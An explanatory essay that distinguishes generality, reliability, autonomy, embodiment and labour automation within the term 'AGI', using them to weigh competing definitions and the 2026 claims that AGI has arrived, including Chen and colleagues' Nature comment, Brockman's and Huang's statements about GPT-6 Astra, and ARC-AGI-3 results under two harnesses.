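# General, reliable, autonomous, embodied: telling AI capabilities apart

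## Five properties that "general intelligence" can cover

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a name for software that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people can, unlike software with a single job, such as playing chess. According to *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), Mark Gubrud coined the term in 1997 in an article about military technologies, and Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised it among computer scientists in 2001. Gubrud's use of the term already combined several properties. His AGI would rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and be usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that otherwise needs a human mind.

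The meaning has shifted since then. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, who finds that many people now say AGI when they mean a superhuman or conscious machine. The ambiguity matters more now that OpenAI has suggested, on releasing its Astra model in September 2026, that AGI may have arrived or be close. Someone who hears that may picture a machine that never makes a mistake, one that works alone for weeks, or one that takes their job, and these could be three different machines.

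"General intelligence" can cover five properties that are useful to distinguish: generality, reliability, autonomy, embodiment and labour automation. A system can have one and lack most of the others, as household machines show.

### The properties, with an everyday machine for each

Generality is the breadth of different tasks a system can perform at a stated level of skill. Early chatbots had breadth in that they would attempt a sonnet, a tax question or a piece of code, though often badly. Agüera y Arcas thinks this was enough, and dates AGI to when machines acquired language. Morris and colleagues disagree. In their view, a model that can write code or do mathematics, but not reliably, is not yet general at a useful level. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, takes a similar but stricter position. He argues that a claim of generality is undefined unless it specifies a set of tasks,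 how often each kind of task comes up, a measure of success, and a budget of time and computing power.

Reliability is how dependably a system succeeds. It includes accuracy, but also whether the system behaves the same way on repeated runs, whether it copes with small changes to the task, and whether its failures are foreseeable and limited in harm. A pocket calculator is reliable but has almost no generality, since it multiplies correctly every time but can do nothing with a sentence.

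Autonomy is how long and how far a system can pursue a goal without human help. An email spam filter can run for years without anyone approving its individual decisions, even though it sometimes marks wanted mail as spam, but its autonomy is narrow because it only sorts mail. Autonomy differs from the freedom that operators grant. A bank may let a crude script move money overnight but require a signature before a much more capable system does the same. The autonomy scale of Morris and colleagues mostly concerns granted freedom. It runs from software as a tool to software as a fully autonomous agent, and they point out that the owners of an AGI might choose to keep it at a low level.

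A robot vacuum cleaner is embodied because it senses and acts in the physical world through a body. But it isn't general, since it only cleans floors, and it isn't fully reliable, since it sometimes gets stuck under furniture.

Labour automation is the replacement of paid human work by machines, so the term describes jobs and payrolls more than the machines themselves. Railway ticket machines took over much of what clerks once did at the counter, although they are narrow and do nothing until a passenger presses a button. Conversely, a machine may be able to do one of a job's tasks for years while the employer keeps paying the person who holds the job.

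### Language models, agents, harnesses and benchmarks

Developers train a language model on a large amount of text to predict the next word. To do this well, the model has to learn grammar and a lot about the world. An agent is a language model that uses software tools to take actions over many steps. The harness is the software around the model that gives it information, stores its notes and carries out its actions. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results.

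The word "agent" is loosely defined. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, under which a language model directs its own process and tool use. An agent that directs itself but fails at its task would still fit Anthropic's definition, and arguably would not fit OpenAI's. The harness causes a separate problem, because an agent's benchmark score reflects both the model and the harness. Lassiter and Bent describe one remedy, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs agents through a common harness on nine benchmarks.

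### What the leading definitions require

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains the best-known definition: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It explicitly requires autonomy, and the word "most" implies breadth. Much paid work is physical, so a strict reading would also require a robot, but Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant this, since the company shut its robotics research division in 2021. They also see a problem with tying the definition to economic value, because a system produces that value only once someone deploys it, and law or custom may keep it out of a job that it could technically do.

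OpenAI's wording has also varied. *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the phrase "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither autonomy nor work. In 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles that give AGI less weight than the charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

Morris and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, separate properties that OpenAI's charter combines. They grade performance, which is how well a system does on a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given performance. They grade autonomy on a separate scale. The level that best fits most older uses of "AGI" is "Competent AGI", which requires a system to perform at or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when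 to ask for help. "Skilled" means that the people in the comparison have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing compares the system only with people who are literate and fluent in English. "Expert" means the 90th percentile and "Virtuoso" the 99th. They match the charter's definition to Virtuoso, two levels above Competent. They don't require a system to have a body or to be deployed. In September 2023 they placed ChatGPT and its rivals at "Emerging AGI", one level below Competent.

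The word "most" is again the weak spot of this scheme. Morris and colleagues declined to specify a list of tasks or the share that a system must pass, and they proposed no benchmark, so two testers could accept the framework and still disagree about a model. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the same work, offers a taxonomy of human cognition as a step towards filling this gap. According to the paper, existing tests cover too little of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

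*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does list the abilities required. It defines an AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...", and takes its list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. Ten abilities count for 10% each, and a total of 100% means AGI. Science, for instance, is worth 2% within general knowledge. A model scores 1% if it is proficient in one of physics, chemistry and biology, and 2% if it is proficient in at least two. A top mark in the American school exam in advanced chemistry is enough to show proficiency in chemistry, provided the model passes checks that it has not memorised the answers.

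Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out physical abilities. An earlier version of the psychologists' map has sixteen broad abilities, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts six physical or sensory ones that they omit. They also state that their score does not directly predict automation. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

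Morris and colleagues had already warned that psychometric tests may not measure in a computer what they measure in a person. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, defines AGI by learning rather than by a list of abilities. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reserves the term for a system that could learn anything a person can learn, with no more practice than a person needs. The idea goes back to François Chollet, who in 2019 defined intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up new skills. His original puzzles show a few examples of a coloured grid changing into another grid, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 instead uses small interactive games with no instructions, so the player must also discover what counts as winning.

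*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that systems of similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. On Chollet's view, which emphasizes efficiency, those systems are far from equally intelligent. A system with a high score may still be unreliable, so *PotARCin* (2026) tests whether a model that has worked out the rule of a puzzle can reuse it in closely related ones.

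The most abstract definition is the oldest of the five. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, boil a large collection of earlier definitions down to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate, and each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. The result is a degree of intelligence, with no threshold for AGI.

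Legg and Hutter decline to list the abilities an agent needs because intelligence might come from capacities humans lack. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, start from humans because humans are the only known example of general intelligence. Legg and Hutter's measure is too abstract to run as a test, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges that it is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) allows the same formula to be used with a smaller set of environments, but the result then depends largely on which environments are chosen.

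| Definition | Generality | Reliability | Autonomy | Body | Labour automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Implied by "outperform" | Required | Unclear | Must outperform workers; replacement not stated |
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent AGI" | Most non-physical tasks, at the median of skilled adults | Part of performance | Graded separately | Not required | Potential is enough |
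| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten cognitive abilities | Partly, through tests for invented facts | Not required | Excluded | Excluded |
| ARC Prize, in *ARC-AGI-3* | Any skill a human can acquire, learned as efficiently | Not stated | Not in the definition, though the games demand it | Not stated; the tests are on screen | Not required |
| Legg and Hutter | All computable environments | No separate requirement | Assumed: the agent acts by itself | Not required | Not required |

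These requirements differ so much that the same system can meet one definition of general intelligence and fail another. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under definitions like those of Hendrycks or Chollet, and it could not be settled under economic definitions, which require evidence that machines have actually substituted for labour. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, so this is an illustration rather than a finding, but the table above supports the same conclusion.

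### The jagged profile, and why it differs from inconsistency

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so someone who is good at calculus can very probably also remember what you told them yesterday. This inference fails badly for language models, as shown by the scores Hendrycks and colleagues gave two OpenAI models.

| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
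|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

These figures are out of date because OpenAI has since released newer models, including Astra, so 57% doesn't show how well the best systems perform today. The figures matter here because they are so uneven. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. Researchers call this a jagged profile, meaning that a system does some tasks at expert level but fails some easy ones.

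A single total represents such a profile poorly, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. It depends on their choice of equal weights, and leaving out memory storage and rescaling the rest would raise GPT-5's score to 63%. They also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part. Taken literally, that comparison favours using the lowest score instead of the sum, and the lowest score is zero for both models. Users compensate for the missing long-term memory by pasting whole archives of text into a model's working memory. This takes a lot of computing and, Hendrycks and colleagues think, fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context.

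Jaggedness is variation in performance across different tasks, while inconsistency is variation across repeated attempts at the same task. For example, two systems might each attempt the same ten tasks ten times. The jagged system solves five of the tasks every time and never solves the other five. The inconsistent system solves every task in half of its attempts. Both average 50%, but users of the jagged system can learn which five tasks to give it and then mostly stop checking its work, while users of the inconsistent system have to keep checking everything.

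More refined averages do not necessarily solve this problem. Majumdar defines a stricter score, the level of performance that a system reaches on all but a small fraction of tasks. If that fraction is one in ten, the jagged system scores zero and the erratic system scores 50%, though many employers would rank them the other way round. This happens because his usual measure of performance on each task is already an average over possible runs, which removes the variation between runs before the score is calculated. To measure that variation, a tester has to repeat the same task and report the spread of results.

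### How the properties depend on one another

The five properties can be related even though testers can measure them separately, just as height and weight are related but measured with different instruments. The same is true of the abilities that make up generality. Hendrycks and colleagues score mathematics and reasoning separately, but note that solving an advanced mathematical problem requires both.

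The clearest dependence among these properties is that long unsupervised work requires reliability. Suppose a job takes 100 steps, every step must be right, and errors are independent. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the whole job about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it finishes about 90% of the time. A user would hardly notice this difference in a short exchange, but it determines whether anyone can leave the system alone for a day. In real work, an agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes does better than this arithmetic suggests, while one whose early mistake spoils everything after it gains little from getting the later steps right. Morris and colleagues accordingly include knowing when to consult a person in their requirements for full autonomy. Reliability doesn't require autonomy, since a calculator is reliable without pursuing any goal.

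How generality depends on a body is less settled. Morris and colleagues leave open the possibility that a system must act in the physical world to gain the knowledge that some cognitive tasks require. Hardware also limits how general a robot can be. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) defines levels for robots, modeled on those for self-driving cars, and higher levels demand more of both the software and the body. A robot with a single task needs a sturdy frame, while one that carries out longer and more complex sequences of actions also needs a body that responds quickly enough.

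Replacing a worker usually takes several properties at once. The night receptionist of a small hotel, for example, needs generality to answer questions nobody foresaw, reliability to avoid losing bookings, autonomy to work without a manager until morning, and embodiment to carry the occasional suitcase or deal with a drunk. A machine that lacked any of these would leave the hotel still paying someone, at least to be on call. Ticket machines could replace clerks without all these properties because the railways changed the work to suit the machines and gave part of the job to passengers. Generality is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for automating labour. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) makes the related point that a general technology transforms society only if it also keeps improving, spreads through the economy and leads to complementary inventions.

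Whether a system automates labour also depends on cost, law and customers' preferences. A system that ran the hotel desk faultlessly in a month's trial would have shown the potential that Morris and colleagues ask for, for that job. It would count as labour automation only once the hotel stopped paying for a receptionist.

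## The claims of 2026 that general intelligence has arrived

In February 2026 *Nature* published a Comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, four academics from philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science, who argued that AGI already exists in the form of large language models. Only weeks earlier Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026). Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that even the 2025 update of Google DeepMind's own scale, the levels by Morris and colleagues, put current systems at "Emerging", short of "Competent". Hassabis and Chen's group were talking about much the same models, so a good part of their disagreement is probably about what "AGI" means.

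### A standard taken from how people judge one another

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, then restate it in terms of breadth and depth. In the passage that Salvaggio (2026) quotes in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, breadth means ability across several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative tasks. Depth means strong performance within those domains. They think any exact threshold for either would be arbitrary, so they rely on clear cases instead. For example, a person has general intelligence, but a pocket calculator does not, even if it multiplies very well.

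We judge whether other people understand something by talking to them and watching which problems they can solve, without looking inside their heads. Chen and colleagues want to judge machines the same way, and they sort the evidence into three tiers, which Johnson describes in an account for the University of California. The lowest tier, named after the Turing test, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues hold that the best models have cleared the lower two tiers, and that it would be odd to insist on the top one when hardly any human reaches it.

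The evidence for the lowest tier is good. In a Turing test, a judge holds text conversations and tries to tell the machine from the person. In March 2025, another group at UC San Diego found that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they picked the actual humans.

The essay argues that we credit strangers with general intelligence on weaker evidence than we have for the models, so withholding it from the models looks like a double standard. Much of the essay answers objections that the models lack something essential, and four of these objections concern properties other than generality.

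Models tend to state false things fluently, which is called hallucination. Chen and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that people also have false memories and biases, often assert them with confidence, and are no less intelligent for it. They add that hallucination is becoming less common. This is a fair answer to whether a model is intelligent, but it leaves out what matters most to a user, which is how predictable the mistakes are. A commenter on the Daily Nous post *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* pointed out that a philosophy professor can say roughly which subjects she is weak on, and her mistakes will mostly be in those subjects, while a model's mistakes are much harder to foresee. Foreseeable failure is a large part of reliability, and Chen and colleagues' standard doesn't require it.

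Chen and colleagues concede that present models do not form goals of their own, and that even a coding agent typically starts only when a user gives it a task. They compare such a model to an imagined Oracle of Delphi that answers every question correctly, but only when asked. They say this oracle would be intelligent, so intelligence does not require autonomy. Will Conner, another commenter at Daily Nous, found this much too quick. Conner argued that it is at least plausible that *general* intelligence includes forming new goals when the situation changes and pursuing them adaptively, and that the oracle example assumes it doesn't. Conner seems right that the example proves less than Chen and colleagues need. It shows that something can be intelligent without taking the initiative, but planning and changing one's plans are among the cognitive tasks that humans do, and the definition they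 start from covers almost all of those tasks.

Their argument that intelligence doesn't require a body has a similar weakness. They argue that people would ascribe intelligence to an alien that communicated only by radio, or to a brain in a vat, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not diminish his. They conclude that demanding a body holds machines to a human template. Daniel Story, also at Daily Nous, pointed out that their own definition of AGI uses a human template. It is based on the tasks that humans can do, and some of those tasks involve controlling a body, so it is awkward for them to call that requirement "anthropocentric". The word "almost" in the definition may allow for this exception, but the exception is a large one.

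The essay is more convincing about money. According to Johnson, it treats speed, efficiency and profitability as things general intelligence may produce, not as part of its definition. It objects that industry leaders expect perfect reliability or instant learning from machines, which nobody expects of an individual person. The distinction seems correct, since costs, laws and customer preferences can keep a capable system out of a job without making it less intelligent.

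Together, these answers limit the claim to generality, at expert depth in many fields, and explicitly set aside the other four properties. That is more modest than "AGI is here" sounds. The standard of comparison is human experts, who also notice many of their own mistakes, keep working without prompting, and can go and look at the thing they are discussing. Someone who hears that a machine has human-level general intelligence is likely to assume it can do all of that too.

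### The reply, and what the two sides disagree about

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, published a short response in *Nature*. In the longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they accuse Chen and colleagues of confusing test results with intelligence and of redefining AGI to fit.

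They argue that a benchmark isolates a narrow skill under controlled conditions, and that developers with a large financial stake in the score train their models on the benchmark itself or on closely similar material. The Turing test is also vulnerable, since the chatbot Eugene Goostman reportedly passed a version of it years ago by exploiting the judges' gullibility. They also cite medical research in which models gave correct answers even when key inputs were missing, and became unstable after minor changes to the questions.

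Another part is about how an answer is reached. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when the pictures were new to them. The three authors deny that this shows abstract or flexible reasoning. They report a modern counterpart in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still tended to rate the source confidently.

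Finally, they suggest that one would expect machines with general intelligence to have a larger effect on the economy than studies indicate. They cite work from 2023 suggesting that AI could reliably perform only a small fraction of the tasks in typical occupations, and an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise total factor productivity, a measure of how much an economy gets out of its labour and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years.

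This last argument is the weakest of the three. Acemoglu's figure is a forecast, and the studies of occupations predate all the agents on sale in 2026. The economic effects would also be small if the models were capable but firms were slow to reorganise around them. The argument also fits poorly with the three authors' criticism, elsewhere in the same reply, of people who define AGI in economic terms. They could consistently treat productivity as evidence without making it the definition, but they would then have to rule out the other explanations, and they don't.

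The reply's appeal to history is mixed too. It cites Legg and Hutter's definition as the original standard, with robustness at its core. But that definition adds up the rewards an agent earns across environments, regardless of how it earns them, so it is itself behavioural and doesn't support the complaint that Chen and colleagues look only at behaviour. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues supports the reply better, since GPT-5 scored only 57% on it, though Marcus helped to write that definition.

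Some of the disagreement is about facts. Chen and colleagues think that models that do well on published tests mostly also do well on problems unlike anything in their training, while their opponents think they often don't. An experiment could settle this, at least for a given model and a given kind of novelty, by using tasks that the developers could not have prepared for.

The news-source experiment, by contrast, would not settle the dispute even if everyone accepted it. Chen and colleagues could still say that an overconfident person is a generally intelligent person with a fault, and their opponents could say that knowing when to withhold judgement is part of intelligence. More data would not help, because each side can describe the result in its own terms. It also would not settle Salvaggio's objection that a model which passes the bar exam only behaves as if it knows the law. He adds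 that engineers built these systems to produce the signs by which we recognise thought, so evaluating them by those signs is circular.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, gives the most careful version of this worry. In principle, a gigantic look-up table could return a sensible reply to any typed message, and nobody would call the table intelligent. Good behaviour is therefore only evidence of intelligence, not its definition, and the strength of that evidence depends on what else we know about the source. We know that a person grew up and went to school, whereas a team of engineers built the model. Maudlin's point weakens the charge of double standards, since it gives a reason for treating the same answers differently. It doesn't help someone decide which tasks to hand to a model, because that decision depends on the answers themselves.

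### Brockman, Huang and a missing definition

Seven months later, the claim came from the industry. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for reporters with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He was more careful in his other remarks that day, saying that people might eventually look back on this period as the arrival of AGI and adding, "I think it might be about this model". He said he believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide for themselves. OpenAI's written announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model the world's most intelligent and aligned and cites benchmark scores as evidence.

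On 6 September, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI used to train Astra, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that Huang put the number of chips at 100,000 after deleting an earlier post that said 300,000. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he also promised 400,000 more, and that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns the same day.

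Neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence for his statement, as the AGI Society, an organisation of AGI researchers, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Brockman had considered the difficulty of defining AGI, though, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He praised Alan Turing for replacing the vague question of whether a machine is intelligent with a test that people could run, and agreed with the interviewer that the meaning of AGI was still unsettled.

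It was also Huang's second announcement of the year. TechSpot (2026) recalls that he cited the popularity of agents such as OpenClaw in the first, and suggests that both times he sounded like someone trying to sell more chips. The March claim is more informative than the September one because it came with an example. Huang imagined an AI that creates a simple web service, which goes viral, gets a few billion people to pay 50 cents each, and later folds. He said many companies of the dot-com era had been no more sophisticated than that. But he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent", as quoted in Find Way's blog post *Jensen Huang's definition of AGI says a lot* (2026).

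So the claim in March was that agents could, with luck, have one temporary commercial success. This takes some autonomy but little generality, and hardly any reliability if thousands of agents try and only one has to succeed. Building Nvidia took decades of decisions that depended on one another. Doing that would require a high degree of all three properties, and Huang said today's agents could not do it.

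| Claim | Properties it asserts | What a listener is likely to add |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, February | Generality at expert depth | Reliability and autonomy, which human experts have |
| Huang, March | Enough autonomy to create a short-lived business | The ability to build and run a lasting company, which he ruled out |
| Brockman, September | None specified | Autonomy and better work than people do in most jobs, as in OpenAI's charter |
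| Huang, September | None specified | Any of the five, including the replacement of workers |

Listeners can reasonably use OpenAI's charter to fill the gap in Brockman's claim, since his own company wrote it. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI governance at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that OpenAI's own definitions expose serious flaws in the claims about Astra. Figures in the launch announcement partly support her. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists among its tests of professional work, and 40.9% on OpenAI's internal data science tasks. Most of the figures have no human score for comparison, so they cannot prove that Astra falls short of people, but they make it hard to believe that the announcement documents a system that outperforms people at most paid work.

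The announcement also gives some evidence of how consistently Astra succeeds. On SRE-Bench, where a model has to work out the logic of a program without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four attempts. For roughly one task in nine, Astra could find the solution but did not find it on the first attempt. This matters much more to someone who has to act on the first answer than to a researcher who can check each answer and try again. OpenAI still describes a role for the user, saying that Astra asks questions when the answer could change the outcome and waits for the user's input on consequential decisions.

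If breadth makes Astra an AGI, it is also unclear why the era should begin with Astra. In OpenAI's own comparison, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher than Astra on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions (65.0% to 57.2%), and on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks (65.7 to 61.2).

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI Institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, since the abilities of earlier models were so uneven. Such a gap would count against the claim if general intelligence means matching every human ability, but much less if it means matching most of them.

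### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

The most interesting evidence for Astra comes from ARC-AGI-3, because its games are meant to pose the unfamiliar problems that Quattrociocchi and colleagues say benchmarks fail to test. The ARC Prize Foundation describes the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. These turn-based games come without instructions, so the player has to explore, learn how each one works, infer the goal from very sparse rewards, and plan how to reach it, revising the plan as new information appears. The designers try to use only basic concepts that everyone has, so that neither language nor general knowledge gives an advantage.

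A player can complete a game without getting a full score, because the scoring also compares the number of actions with a human baseline. To set the baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but that figure isn't an ordinary player's score. OpenAI estimates from the published logs of the human games that the average tester scored 48% on the public set.

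Astra's headline score is 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. The difference is in what the model can remember. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. When the conversation grows too long, this harness also uses compaction, which replaces the older part with a summary.

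With the Standard harness, a player forgets its reasoning after every move and has only the board and its own notes to work from. It can carry on if the notes are good, but otherwise it has to work the game out again. The full results suggest that this forgetting, and not the puzzles themselves, held Astra back. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

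| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, more thinking generally raised the score, although, oddly, the model did better with none than with a little. With the Provider Adapter, more thinking made almost no difference, because even the worst setting scored above 96%. Remembering was also more efficient than working things out again. On the games that Astra solved both ways, runs with the Provider Adapter were about 3.7 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes.

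OpenAI had argued for these settings before Astra came out, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the official leaderboard. OpenAI read some of the attempts and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI says that it trains its models to work with these settings and uses them in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, so a test without them measures something that no customer would use.

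That is a good argument if the question is what the product can do. ARC Prize wants to compare models from different companies through the same minimal interface, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way, using only its own notes. Both views are understandable. An employer doesn't care whether a worker keeps the details in her head or in a well-designed filing system. But a developer's memory system that works for a ChatGPT conversation may not work for a six-month project, whereas a model that is good at deciding what to write down could use that skill anywhere. ARC Prize now reports both scores and labels them.

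A table can easily mislead when it compares scores from different harnesses. OpenAI's launch announcement lists 99.9% for Astra next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and only a footnote explains that Astra ran with OpenAI's own settings. On the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 7.8%. The improvement is very large either way.

At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model has understood how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize admits it had expected that a machine might solve the games but would need much more trial and error than a person. Astra kept its notes in a kind of algebraic shorthand it devised, recording where objects were, how they interacted, and which actions it had to take in what order.

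Efficiency in this sense counts only moves, not the computing between them or the training before the first one. The result is still evidence of quick learning in an unfamiliar setting, and one part of the reply to Chen and colleagues now looks dated, because a model that merely recombined familiar answers should not have done this well on games it had to figure out by playing. Chen's group had said this kind of evidence was unnecessary. They answered the objection that models need far more examples than children do by arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. ARC Prize defines AGI by how efficiently a system picks up new skills, so under its definition the difference in learning time would be what matters.

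Even so, ARC Prize declines to call Astra an AGI. When it launched the benchmark, it said that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI, and it still holds that view because the games are tightly bounded. Their rules are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each game has a fixed goal that the player can complete. The real world is messier and more open-ended. In terms of the five properties, the result shows that Astra can learn a new task of a certain kind and, within one game, set its own course without instructions. ARC Prize lists one score for each setting, so it is unclear how much the result would vary if Astra played the same games again. The benchmark also does not involve a body or anyone's job.

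### Older tests, and ten tasks from a bet

There is no generally accepted test for AGI. Unlike Huang, the AGI Society assessed Astra against as many proposed tests as it could find, some of them decades old. The only evidence in its table for Turing's imitation game comes from earlier GPT models. To pass the Lovelace Test, a machine must originate something that its designers cannot explain through its design. To pass Nilsson's employment test, it must be able to do the jobs that people are paid to do.

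Several of the proposed tests require a robot. In the best known, the coffee test, a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes this test, which is often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The Robot Student Test would have a robot attend university alongside human students. Astra can't attempt either test on its own because it has no hands. If one accepts the radio-alien argument of Chen and colleagues, this is not a failure of intelligence, but anyone who thinks that finding the coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen itself takes intelligence will see a large gap in the evidence.

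The AGI Society also cautions readers to check whose abilities are under discussion, since a company's systems may together do almost everything even if no single one does. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI announced a proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations that describe fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra then helped to formalise and verify it. If the proof holds up, it is strong evidence of OpenAI's research ability, but Astra can't simply be credited with it.

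Marcus replied to Huang within hours, complaining of "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. He pointed to a list of ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had drawn up for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. Success on eight of the ten would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The tasks include mastering the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, reliably writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a layperson's description, writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, and making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel.

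Unlike Brockman's and Huang's statements, this list sets a test that Marcus could lose. It also requires more reliability than most definitions do, since several of the tasks rule out bugs or invented facts. But Forrester, a market research firm, objects that several of the requirements look more like superintelligence than AGI. That seems right for the Pulitzer and Nobel requirements. Very few people could meet either, so a machine that failed both might still be as general as the people who use it. Chen and colleagues place revolutionary discoveries in their superhuman tier for the same reason. A system could fail both and still pass, but it would have to succeed at the other eight tasks.

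### What Microsoft's contract made of the word

For several years the definition of AGI also had commercial consequences. Under OpenAI's original arrangement with Microsoft, its largest early backer, Microsoft's licence covered only technology short of AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it. Because OpenAI could end Microsoft's access by declaring that it had reached AGI, Microsoft had a strong reason to want a demanding definition.

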